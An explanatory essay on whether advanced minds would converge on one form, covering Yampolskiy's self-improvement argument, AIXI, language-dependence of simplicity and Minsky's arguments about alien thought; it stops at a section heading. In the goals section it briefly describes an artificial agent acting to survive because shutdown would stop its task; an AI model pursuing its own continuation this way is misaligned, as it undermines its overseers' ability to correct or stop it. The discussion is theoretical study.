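# Would advanced minds everywhere be alike? The convergence of superintelligence and the argument against anthropomorphism

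## What it would mean for all advanced minds to be alike

According to the single-form claim, sufficiently advanced intelligences end up as essentially the same mind, whatever their origin. This would include software that rewrites its own code, distant descendants of humanity and beings from another planet. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) proposed one version of the claim, that all systems able to keep improving themselves would, under certain conditions, arrive at the same architecture.

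The opposing view is that there is a vast "space of possible minds", as the philosopher Aaron Sloman called it. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes the animals on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial intelligence that anyone might build. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (Read the Sequences) that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

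The two pictures are compatible. Yampolskiy argued in *The Universe of Minds* (2014) that the number of possible minds is infinite, and a year later he proposed that self-improving minds converge. The first claim concerns which minds could exist, and the second concerns where development leads. Minds that start out different could still develop into the same form. The dispute is over whether anything makes advanced minds converge, and in what respects.

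### Intelligence, superintelligence and goals

Any answer depends on what "advanced" means. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for common features in definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and other experts. Most describe an individual who can succeed or fail at some goal in an environment they cannot fully know in advance. Legg and Hutter therefore defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it. A pocket calculator scores low because it does only one kind of task, though it does it very well. A person who moves to a foreign city, learns the language and finds work shows the broader ability that the definition describes.

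The definition has a mathematical form. The agent sends actions to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a guessing game. Two coins fall in each round, the agent guesses the number of heads beforehand, and a correct guess earns the reward. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Its overall score is a sum over all environments that a computer could simulate:

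Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so simpler environments carry more weight.

The formula has no term for how the agent works, so two agents with nothing in common inside can have the same score if they achieve the same results. It also doesn't favour any particular goal, since the environment determines what earns reward. The definition therefore leaves open whether advanced minds would converge.

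A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, applied the word to an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. AlphaGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A single system that outdid the best mathematicians, diplomats and engineers at their own work would be a fair candidate. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a stricter standard, under which a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Bostrom left open what such a mind would consist of and whether it would be conscious.

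The word "level" calls for some care. Much discussion of AI assumes what *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls a linear model, in which all intelligent beings can be ranked on one scale. Legg and Hutter's formula produces a single number, but an average can hide large differences between tasks. Genewein and colleagues themselves expect that the abilities of real systems may be jagged compared with human ones, high on one task and low on the next. Two minds could therefore be equally advanced but good at different things.

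A mind's goals are a separate matter from its ability, and they come in two kinds. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) describes final goals as the ones to which an agent fits everything else it does. Filing a tax return, for example, is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone. People file to stay out of trouble, and they want to stay out of trouble so that they can pursue whatever they care about.

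The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Many people value their own survival for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an artificial agent might not, but might still act to survive because it could not otherwise finish its task. The two kinds of agent might be hard to tell apart by their behavior until the task was done.

### Five respects in which minds could be alike

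"The same mind" can mean several things. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy sorted possible minds by design, knowledge, physical form, abilities and goals. A slightly different division is more useful for questions about convergence.

| Respect | What it covers | An example of likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Design | How a mind works inside: its parts, its code or wiring, its way of learning | Two programs run the same algorithm |
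| Concepts | The categories in which a mind describes the world | Two astronomers on different planets both use the idea of an orbit |
| Means | What a mind does to get what it wants | Two firms with different products both build up cash |
| Final goals | What a mind wants for its own sake | Two people both want an end to a disease |
| Number | How many independent decision-makers there are | Two companies merge and act under one board |

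Two minds can share a design and concepts but have different goals. Suppose two chess engines have identical code except for one sign. Both represent the board in the same way, look ahead through the same continuations and score the resulting positions by the same rules. They therefore share a design and concepts, including what counts as a strong position or an exposed king. But the first engine picks moves that lead to high scores for its own side, while the changed sign makes the second pick moves that lead to low ones, so it plays to lose. An inspector who read the code but missed that sign would expect the second engine to play to win.

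The engines' means overlap only in part. They will mostly make different moves, but each would choose better, by its own standard, with more time on the clock. Minds with no final goal in common can also share means. Bostrom imagines one AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Both would have a reason to stay in existence.

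The engines show that goals can vary while design and concepts stay fixed, but they don't show that this is true of every mind. A chess engine keeps its goal in one replaceable line of code because its programmers wrote it that way, and a brain has no such line. Bostrom holds that intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal, and Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that even superintelligent agents could have essentially arbitrary goals. Opponents can reply that a deep enough understanding of the world would change what a mind wants, though that claim needs a separate argument. If they are right, minds with similar concepts would eventually have similar goals.

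Number differs from the other four features because one mind cannot have it by itself. Genewein and colleagues allow that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so counting bodies or running programs will not give the number of minds. The number depends on whether the instances decide independently. Two minds can be alike and still be separate, as when identical twins apply for the same job and each wants to get it. Conversely, partners with quite different characters can bind themselves to a common decision.

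Evidence that advanced minds are alike in one way therefore doesn't show, without further argument, that they are alike in others. If we discovered that all capable systems form the same concept of a tree, we would still know little about whether they want to plant trees or burn them.

### Convergence, descent and copying

Convergence occurs when things with different starting points arrive at the same feature because of shared constraints, rather than common ancestry or copying. The eyes of octopuses and humans are a standard example from biology. Both are camera eyes, with a single chamber and a lens that focuses an image onto a light-sensitive retina. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* that the last common ancestor of the two lineages had no image-forming eye. Light travels and bends in the same way for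 every animal, and a lens in front of a retina is a good way to form an image.

Octopus and human eyes are only partly alike. Hanke and Kelber (2020), in *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, describe a retina that faces the opposite way from the human one and has a different type of light-sensing cell. Light strikes these cells directly in octopuses and squid, but in humans it first passes through several layers of other cells. The human retina also begins to process the image before passing the signal on, whereas the octopus retina sends its signals straight to large optic lobes in the brain. Gavriouchkina and colleagues examined nearly 100,000 individual cells from a squid and found support for an old idea that the outer layer of these lobes does the same work as the inner retina in humans. The general plan of the eye and part of its function therefore converged, but much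 of its construction did not.

Common descent produces another kind of likeness. Yudkowsky observes in Read the Sequences that ATP synthase, the molecular machine cells use to make their chemical fuel, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. They all inherited it rather than evolving it separately. Copying produces likeness even more directly, since a digital mind can be duplicated exactly, memories included, and two fresh copies will agree about nearly everything.

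Similarity between advanced minds is good evidence that something forces minds to be alike only if those minds arose independently. Suppose a feature is certain to appear in an advanced mind if shared constraints force it, and otherwise appears by chance in one mind out of ten. Finding the feature in one mind multiplies the odds that constraints force it by ten. Finding it in a second mind with a separate origin multiplies them by ten again, for a total factor of one hundred. If the second mind is a copy of the first, it would have the feature either way, so the factor stays at ten. In general, if the feature appears by chance with probability p, finding it in n independent minds multiplies the odds by 1/pⁿ, while finding it in one mind and any number of its copies multiplies them by only 1/p.

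Real cases often lie somewhere between independence and copying, as the eye does. More than 60 per cent of the gene transcripts (the working copies of genes) in the octopus eye have counterparts in vertebrate eyes, according to research that Gavriouchkina and colleagues cite. Their own comparisons suggest that two types of light-sensing cell and two groups of nerve cells may already have existed in the distant common ancestor. *Developmental Principles*, a discussion of general rules in biology, lists a stronger possibility, that the convergence is an illusion because both lineages drew on an old set of genes that first evolved for another purpose. Although whole eyes evolved twice, their ingredients probably evolved only once, so the pair counts for somewhat less than two separate cases.

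Any estimate of how common convergence is must also count the cases where it did not happen. Octopuses have camera eyes, but most molluscs, the group they belong to, have simpler ones. Optics makes the camera eye a good solution for some animals, but others can sense light without one, and a creature that lived in total darkness would not face that constraint at all. For *all* advanced minds to converge on a feature, the constraint behind it would have to apply to all of them, wherever they live and whatever they want.

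Present-day AI is an especially awkward case because it learns from humans. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text, most of it by humans, and is then trained further as an assistant or agent. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy calls such models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, shaped by pressures quite unlike those of natural selection, but adds that they remain rooted in the human material they absorb. When a language model expresses curiosity, it may have developed a trait that any capable mind would develop, or it may have picked up the habit from people who wrote about being curious, and we can't tell which from the resemblance alone.

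### Human traits as a first guess

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something non-human without sufficient grounds. Bostrom's examples are a driver whose car "didn't want to start" and a customer who believes a vending machine is taking a long time to think. Saying that a chimpanzee is afraid is not anthropomorphism if it behaves as though frightened, because there are good grounds for the claim, including a nervous system much like a human one and a fairly recent common ancestor. There are no grounds of that sort for attributing human traits to a mind that shares no ancestry with humans and learned nothing from them.

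Convergence could provide a different reason to expect human traits in advanced minds. If all advanced minds converge on something like the human mind, human traits are a fair guess about any of them, just as a biologist who hears that an unknown animal has a camera eye would expect it to have a lens. If they do not, each trait needs its own argument. Convergence on a single form would not be enough, because that form might have very little in common with the human mind. Any advanced mind would then be a better guide to the others than people would be.

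The argument that all advanced minds would share a trait depends on which trait it is. Very different minds might all be curious as a means to their goals, if finding things out helps with almost any goal. Kindness for its own sake is a final goal, so it would need a different source. A mind could also treat others well only because cooperation served its other goals, and this would look like kindness for as long as cooperation remained useful.

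## The argument that self-improving minds would end in one design

Yampolskiy's argument for a single design concerns software that improves itself recursively. Each version of such a program would be better than the last, both at its tasks and at making further improvements. Over many rounds, the program might replace nearly all its original code. Yampolskiy distinguishes this from ordinary tuning, in which a fixed procedure adjusts other parts of a program and the gains soon dwindle.

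No such software existed when he wrote, but AI now plays a large part in its own development. METR, an independent evaluator, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

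### Yampolskiy's four steps

The argument for convergence is short enough to set out as a list.

1. Intelligence has an upper limit.
2. Self-improving systems eventually reach the limit, whatever design they start from and whatever route they take.
3. They then try to become faster, and to do so they shrink their source code until they find the smallest program with that level of ability.
4. The smallest program is the same for all of them, so they end with one architecture, "a practically computable agent similar to AIXI".

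Yampolskiy also mentions that sufficiently intelligent systems might deduce the final design from basic physics and the mathematics of program length, instead of searching for it.

He puts the argument under the heading "RSI (recursive self-improvement) Convergence Theorem", but he offers no proof and calls the idea an intuition. He also grants three exceptions. Systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, and they will not converge if several programs of maximum ability are equally short or if the systems are specialists suited to different environments.

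Yampolskiy thinks that if the argument is right, a single decision-maker, which Bostrom calls a singleton, would end up in control of everything. He also thinks superintelligences in distant parts of the universe could cooperate without contact, because each would know that the other was the same agent and could simulate what it would do. He suggests that humanity may be on a slower path to the same endpoint, in which case people could learn their destiny and purpose by studying the final architecture.

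### How AIXI works

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes it as the "essentially unique agent" that follows from one formal definition of intelligence. If that were right, AIXI would be a natural design for advanced minds to converge on.

As in Legg and Hutter's definition, the agent acts and an unknown environment responds with observations and rewards. AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing these responses as a hypothesis about the environment, and discards any program that disagrees with what it has seen so far. Each remaining program q gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then takes each possible plan, works out how much reward the plan would earn under each program, and adds up these amounts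 in proportion to the weights. It carries out the first action of the best plan, takes in the response and does the whole calculation again. In symbols, the best plan is

π* = arg max_π Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(π, q)

Here R(π, q) is the total future reward that plan π would earn if program q were the real environment. The sum runs over all the programs that fit the agent's experience, and "arg max" picks the plan that makes the sum largest. A plan includes a response to everything the agent might later observe.

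Suppose the agent has two buttons, each of which gives either one unit of reward or nothing, and only three programs are possible. In "Left", which is 3 bits long, only the left button gives a reward. In "Right", which is 5 bits long, only the right button does. In "Switch", which is 8 bits long, only the left button gives a reward for the first two rounds, and only the right button does from then on. The weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256. AIXI presses the left button first, because the programs that reward this choice have more combined weight. If it gets a reward, it discards "Right". "Left" is now 32 times as likely as "Switch", so AIXI presses the left button again. If that button gives nothing in the third round, only "Switch" still fits, and AIXI moves to the right button.

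The real AIXI does this with infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce its next output, so AIXI cannot run on any computer. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents it as a gold standard for practical programs. Yampolskiy expects minds to converge on a computable program similar to AIXI, but many different programs could fit that description. Hutter's own version, AIXItl, limits the length of the programs it considers and the time it spends on them, and *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) presents alternatives.

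### The same code with opposite aims

AIXI maximises reward, but its formula doesn't specify what earns reward, which depends on the signal it receives from its environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows this by starting from a more general agent whose values are left unspecified. AIXI is the version of that agent that values reward from the environment.

Suppose two AIXI agents with identical code each control a pump at the same reservoir. The first gets a reward r between 0 and 1 that rises with the water level, and the second gets 1 − r. The first will pump water in, and the second will pump it out. Leike and Hutter (2015) use the same inversion in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to turn an agent that seeks the lowest possible reward into one that seeks the highest.

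Even if the convergence argument succeeded completely, it would therefore establish less than Yampolskiy infers from it. People could not learn their purpose from the final architecture, because an architecture of this kind contains no particular purpose. A shared design also would not make all the agents into one decision-maker, as the example of the two agents at the reservoir shows. Final goals might still converge, but for some other reason.

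Cooperation at a distance is harder to assess. Two copies in exactly the same situation would not need to simulate each other, since each could treat its own choice as a sign of what the other would choose. But minds in different galaxies would have seen different things and might receive different rewards, so each would have to work out the other's circumstances as well as its code. AIXI would have trouble doing this because it considers only computable environments, which, as Genewein and colleagues point out, excludes any environment that contains another AIXI. A computable relative would have trouble too. Yampolskiy himself raises the objection that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, with none left to record the result. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that can reason about others like themselves, so the obstacle may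 not be permanent, but even agents with identical architectures would still need to work out each other's circumstances.

### Whether there is a top level to reach

Physics gives some support to the claim that intelligence has an upper limit. A finite region with finite energy can hold only so much information and perform only so many operations. Some tasks also have a limit of their own. Programs can already play perfect checkers, so no future program will play it better. But the physical limit is higher for a mind with more matter and energy, and two programs can both play perfect checkers while choosing their moves by different methods.

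Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects to the idea of a top level of intelligence because he thinks intelligence has no single scale. He says no scientific evidence supports ranking animals such as a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond human memory, but it is much worse than people at other things. Kelly expects artificial minds to be just as uneven, because improving one ability usually means giving up some of another. He adds that two computers are equivalent only if time and memory are unlimited, so in real time the material a mind runs on affects what kinds of thinking it can do well.

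Legg and Hutter's single score shows that a scale is possible, but the ranking of agents with different strengths can depend on how the environments are weighted. Kelly went further and doubted that any one machine would outdo people at everything. That doubt looks weaker now because, as Genewein and colleagues note, current models are already superhuman in many respects. A system with more computing power can also improve in many ways at once, and a general system can build or use specialised tools.

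Trade-offs matter most, however, when resources are fixed, as they are for a mind at a physical limit. It can no longer get better at everything by adding hardware. If it gives more memory to chess, it has less for poker. Yampolskiy uses the same two games to illustrate how hard it is to say that one program is better than another, and he writes that every change gains in some areas and loses in others. Minds at the limit could then make different trade-offs, with no further improvement to make them more alike.

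AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter point out that no computable agent can equal it, although computable agents can come as close as one likes. So for every agent that could actually exist, there is another that scores higher. Systems that kept improving by this measure would approach AIXI's score without reaching a common stopping point.

The agent that Leike and Hutter use to prove this has almost nothing in common with AIXI. It follows a lookup table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise during the first k steps, then repeats one fixed action forever. It can score nearly as well as AIXI because their version of the score gives less weight to later rewards. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, everything after step 44 makes up less than 1 per cent of the total, so an agent with a table for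 the first 44 steps scores within 0.01 of AIXI. Building it would be impractical, since the table would need nearly 18 trillion entries even if the agent could observe only one of two things at each step. But it shows that two agents can both score close to the maximum with entirely different designs.

Self-improving minds that start from different designs may not end in the same one. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would reach a fixed point, where it stops improving. This is only the best version that this compiler can find, and a compiler with other methods could stop at a different one. Yampolskiy mentions a similar risk for minds, which is that the landscape of possible designs may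 have local maxima, designs that no small change will improve even though better ones exist. A mind that could redesign itself from scratch might escape a local maximum, but his argument gives no reason to think that all minds would.

### Short programs and fast programs

The third step seems to me the least convincing part of the argument,

 because short programs are often slow. A program that plays perfect chess can fit on a page. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game, and then picks the move with the best guaranteed result. It would never get as far as its first move, because there are far too many games. Strong chess engines search only a small part of this tree and rely on stored knowledge about which positions are good. That makes them longer than the one-page program and vastly faster.

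AIXI is the extreme case. Its formula fits on one line, but no computer could finish running it in any amount of time. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. In practice, progress comes from heuristics that narrow the search and from large trained networks that store the results of earlier computation.

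Smaller code sometimes runs faster, because a compact program may fit into the fast memory next to a processor and signals have less far to travel in a smaller machine. But this is only a reason to remove code that slows the program overall. A mind that wanted speed would keep any stored result that was quicker to look up than to recompute. Earlier in the same paper, Yampolskiy says it is not obvious how the size of a program's code would change as the program improved itself.

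Perhaps the argument could do without short code, and minds could converge on the fastest program instead. The trouble is that some problems have no fastest program, as the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967. Choose any speed-up you like, such as from T steps to log₂ T steps. Blum's theorem guarantees that there is a problem for which every program P has a faster rival Q, with

T_Q(n) ≤ log₂ T_P(n)

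for all but a finite number of inputs n, where T is the number of steps a program takes. If P needs a million steps, Q needs about 20. The theorem applies to Q as well, so Q has a faster rival of its own, and the sequence never ends.

Blum constructed these problems for the proof, and they may not resemble anything a mind would need to solve. The exceptions could also include every input small enough to come up in practice. So although the theorem shows that one can't assume a problem has a best program, it doesn't show that advanced minds would keep getting faster forever.

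### Shortest in which language?

Even if advanced minds did look for the shortest program, a program's length would still depend on the language it is written in. Sorting a list takes one word in a language with a built-in command for it, and several lines in a language without one.

A result called the invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in language A, and K_B(x) the length of the shortest one in language B. Then there is a constant c such that, for every x,

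|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

This is because a program in A will run in B if you put in front of it an interpreter, a program in B that carries out A's instructions. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The constant is tiny relative to the length of a very long program, but it can still decide which of two designs is shorter. Suppose c is 1,000 bits, and in language A one design takes 50,000 bits and a rival takes 50,400. In language B the first design could take up to 51,000 bits and the rival as few as 49,400, which would reverse the order. The theorem guarantees the same order in both languages only if the gap is more than 2,000 bits. Two systems that started out in different languages could therefore settle on different programs, each the shortest in its own language. They could agree to use a common language, but the argument gives no reason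 to expect minds with no contact to pick the same one.

Self-improving systems would also find it hard to know when to stop shortening their own programs. To be sure that a program is the shortest with a given ability, a system has to rule out all the shorter ones. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program has a property such as high intelligence. A system could keep finding shorter versions of itself, and could prove that some of them behave in the same way, without ever learning whether an even shorter one exists.

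### AIXI depends on the language too

If the choice of language affected only the length of the code, minds might still converge on the same behavior. This is roughly true for pure prediction. A predictor that gives more weight to shorter programs makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate, and changing the language adds at most a constant number. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee, because it has to act on its predictions. They state their results in terms of universal Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program, and choosing a machine amounts to choosing a language.

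Their main construction works for any computable rule of behavior, however foolish. They design a machine on which a short program describes a world that is normal as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives it no further reward once it breaks the rule. Because the program is short, AIXI considers this world very likely. While the agent obeys, it sees only a normal world, so it never finds evidence against this belief. It never disobeys to test the belief because it expects that doing so would lose it too much reward.

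For example, suppose AIXI thinks the odds are 10 to 1 that it lives in such a world. If it breaks the rule, it has only a 1 in 11 chance of getting any more reward, so it can expect at most 1/11, or about 0.09, where 1 is the best possible result. It will therefore keep obeying as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Leike and Hutter apply this to the task of predicting a series of bits. If following the rule means predicting only every third bit correctly, AIXI will still follow it and earn an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2.

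The result is even stronger for agents with a finite lifetime. Whatever such an agent does, there is some machine on which AIXI would do exactly the same, so "AIXI" does not specify any particular behavior until someone chooses the machine. The intelligence score also depends on this choice, and an AIXI that scores highest on one machine can score close to the lowest when the score uses another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a choice that stops AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, from taking any action at all. These results also bear on *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the work that Yampolskiy cites for AIXI, in which Hutter expects the agent to be universally optimal but does not prove it.

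Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine for a sensible mind to use instead. Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily different machines can simulate each other, but found that the calculation does not converge. Requiring short translations between machines doesn't help much either. If the rule controls the agent whenever it expects more than 1/8, the bad machine needs only about 3 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

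Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions one such method, which corrects for a bad starting point over time. But Leike and Hutter warn that an agent with this kind of guarantee has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In a world where some mistakes are fatal, the agent might not survive long enough to benefit.

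### What shared physics could still do

The best way to defend Yampolskiy's position is to give up the single shortest program and argue from physics instead. Real minds have to store and move information in matter, so they cannot run on every machine that a mathematician can define. The time, energy and space they need depend on the same physical laws everywhere. Genewein and colleagues list several of the resulting limits, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and the most information that fits in a given space. Such limits rule out the giant lookup table and the search through every game of chess.

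The designs that survive might form a small family. Each would compress experience into a model of the world, use the model to make predictions, search only the more promising plans and store results likely to be useful again. This idea has some theoretical support. Genewein and colleagues describe work in which a good predictor could do most of what AIXI does, and they suggest that training a large network to predict internet text is a limited approximation of the same ideal. They also say that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. If engineers arrived at a similar design largely by trial and error, that is modest evidence that practical constraints lead to it.

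But physics also creates trade-offs that have no single solution. A signal at the speed of light crosses a mind 30 centimetres wide in about a nanosecond, and takes more than eight hours to cross one as wide as Neptune's orbit. The small mind can react much faster, but the large one can remember and compute far more, so which design is better depends on what the mind has to do.

Kelly mentions that aircraft engineers took their inspiration from flapping wings but ended up with propellers and a fixed wing, which no animal has. Birds and aeroplanes both get lift by pushing air downwards, yet they share hardly any parts. Advanced minds might likewise share a general plan but differ in code, materials and organisation. That would still be a form of convergence, but such minds could not assume that they were copies of one another, or reliably predict each other's choices by looking at their own.

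## Whether different minds must arrive at the same ideas

Minds with different designs could still have the same ideas. An abacus and a pocket calculator share no parts, yet both give 12 for 7 plus 5. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that intelligent aliens would think much as people do, so people and aliens could learn to talk to each other if the aliens were willing. He called his arguments "very weak", but they are specific enough to test.

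Minsky used "intelligence" to mean the ability to quickly solve hard problems, such as those a species must solve to build spaceships. He estimated that flight took a trillion bird-years to evolve, while people needed only hundreds of person-years to work out how to fly.

### Economics and sparseness

Minsky's first principle, which he called economics, is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. To manage them it needs symbols for objects, causes and goals.

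Dividing the world into objects makes learning possible. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a quadrillion. A creature that treated each combination as new would never see the same thing twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. A creature that groups some of the features into a cup can recognise the cup on another table. Understanding causes lets it predict which actions lead to which results. Goals let it judge its progress and replace a hard problem with several easier ones. Minsky took this last idea from the General Problem Solver, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's theory from the late 1950s. He could not prove that every intelligent being would solve problems this way, but he knew of no other method that was comparably powerful.

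This is a good reason to expect any capable mind to divide the world into objects of some kind, but a weaker reason to expect the same objects. An animal that hunted by smell in dark water might divide its surroundings into plumes and currents, and take little notice of the solid bodies they came from.

The second principle, sparseness, is meant to fill this gap. Minsky argued that when two relatively simple processes produce similar things, those things are usually identical. There are few simple sets of rules, and each has a vast number of consequences, so someone who wants slightly different consequences will rarely find another simple set of rules that produces them. Any mind that starts with simple ideas should therefore come across the same few.

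His main example is arithmetic. If we remove the number 4, so that 5 comes straight after 3, then 2 + 2 has to be 5, which makes 5 an even number, along with 7 and 9. The sum 5 + 5 has to be 9, the eighth number on the new list. Once everything is consistent, the result is ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers. Making two numbers equal disrupts arithmetic more. If 139 is the same as 145, then 6 is zero and 4 + 5 is 3. Clocks use a system like this for hours, but a shepherd couldn't use it to keep track of a flock.

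As a schoolboy, Minsky also tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of two, and he concluded that no such arithmetic exists. One does exist if one unit of each sign adds up to zero, but it is the complex numbers in another notation, which supports his point better than his own conclusion did.

Richard Dedekind had proved a general result of this kind in 1888. It concerns collections that have a first member, in which each member has its own next member, the sequence never returns to the start, and counting forward from the first member eventually reaches all the others. Dedekind showed that any two such collections are the same apart from the names of their members. So minds that count at all will agree about numbers, though the proof does not show that every mind would count.

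### Running the smallest machines

Minsky's evidence that simple searches lead to counting came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They set out to examine every possible computer program, in the form of Turing machines, starting with the smallest. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of squares, each holding a symbol such as 0 or 1, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

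A machine with two states, A and B, and two symbols needs only four rules. In one such machine, state A moves right across any 1s until it reaches a 0, which it replaces with a 1 before turning back in state B. State B does the same towards the left. On a tape of 0s, this machine writes a row of 1s that grows by one each time it turns back.

Minsky reported that some of the first few thousand machines stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few interesting ones all did the same thing, repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. He called these A-machines, and he called any that would act similarly but not identically B-machines. He thought that even the simplest B-machine must be much more complicated, so a brain would be unlikely to think of one before it had found many A-machines.

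The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2016) writes in *Farewell, Marvin Minsky (1927–2016)* that the experiment covered all 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols. Minsky and Bobrow reduced them to "thirty-odd cases" by hand. Minsky later told Wolfram that after so much effort he had not felt like going further.

### How soon variety appears

Others went further. The usual count of machines is higher than Wolfram's because it includes machines whose rules can halt them. Each rule of a two-state machine then has 2 symbols, 2 directions and 3 next steps (state A, state B or halt) to choose from. That makes 12 options per rule, so four rules give 12⁴ = 20,736 machines. Somos (2000) gives the formula for n states, (4(n + 1))²ⁿ, in *A052200*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

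Much of the growth in this number is duplication, since many machines differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) removed most of the duplicates and worked out what every remaining machine with up to five states does on a blank tape. They also proved how long such a machine can run before halting, if it halts at all.

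| States | Possible machines | Machines left after removing duplicates | Longest run before halting (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,736 | 61 | 6 |
| 3 | 16,777,216 | 5,417 | 21 |
| 4 | 25,600,000,000 | 858,909 | 107 |
| 5 | 63,403,380,965,376 | 181,385,789 | 47,176,870 |

The last column seems to count against Minsky's argument. In *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the longest run as reasonably under control up to four states, after which it "achieves liftoff". With six states, a machine's behavior can depend on unsolved mathematics. A six-state machine called Antihydra halts only if a certain sequence of whole numbers ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones, and Blanchard and colleagues could not tell whether it does.

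But the longest run describes only the most extreme machine of each size. Most small programs still behave as simply as the ones Minsky saw. About 27 per cent of the five-state machines halt, another 70 per cent fall into a loop that a simple test can detect, and only about 6 million, or 3 per cent, do anything harder to analyse.

Many of the more interesting machines count, as Minsky would have expected, but they use several notations. Blanchard and colleagues found machines that count in base 2, base 3 and even base 3/2. Others write each number as a sum of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, where each is the sum of the two before it), so that 17 becomes 13 + 3 + 1. One of these machines has only nine rules. If counting this way makes it a B-machine, B-machines are much less complicated than Minsky supposed. If the machine is only writing the same numbers in a new way, it doesn't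 contradict his claim about arithmetic, and aliens could have the same numbers as us but write them differently.

Wolfram found complex behavior even closer to the point where Minsky stopped searching. There are about 3 million Turing machines with two states and three symbols. Most behave simply, but a few behave in immensely complicated ways, and one is universal, meaning it can run any program. In the Wolfram Institute's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, he says rich behavior is very common among programs small enough to list.

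The experiment supports Minsky about the order in which ideas appear, but only very small processes lack alternatives. A mind that can build a spaceship must use processes with far more than nine rules. Sparseness would still matter if minds found counting first and built everything else on it. That assumes they search in order of simplicity, whereas natural selection modifies whatever an animal already has and keeps what helps it reproduce.

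The choice of a Turing machine may also have favoured arithmetic. Its tape is a row of separate squares, so lengthening a string is one of the easiest things it can do. In a device using smoothly varying voltages, the simplest processes would be decay and oscillation, and counting would be harder. As with Yampolskiy's shortest program, simplicity depends partly on the language.

Minsky wrote that his argument might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control over the physical world. More advanced aliens might have concerns that people could not understand, though he hoped they would at least keep their old ways of accounting for space and time, which could serve as common ground. He also said that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. The argument is therefore weakest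 for superintelligence, where the single-form claim most depends on it.

### Minds in the weather

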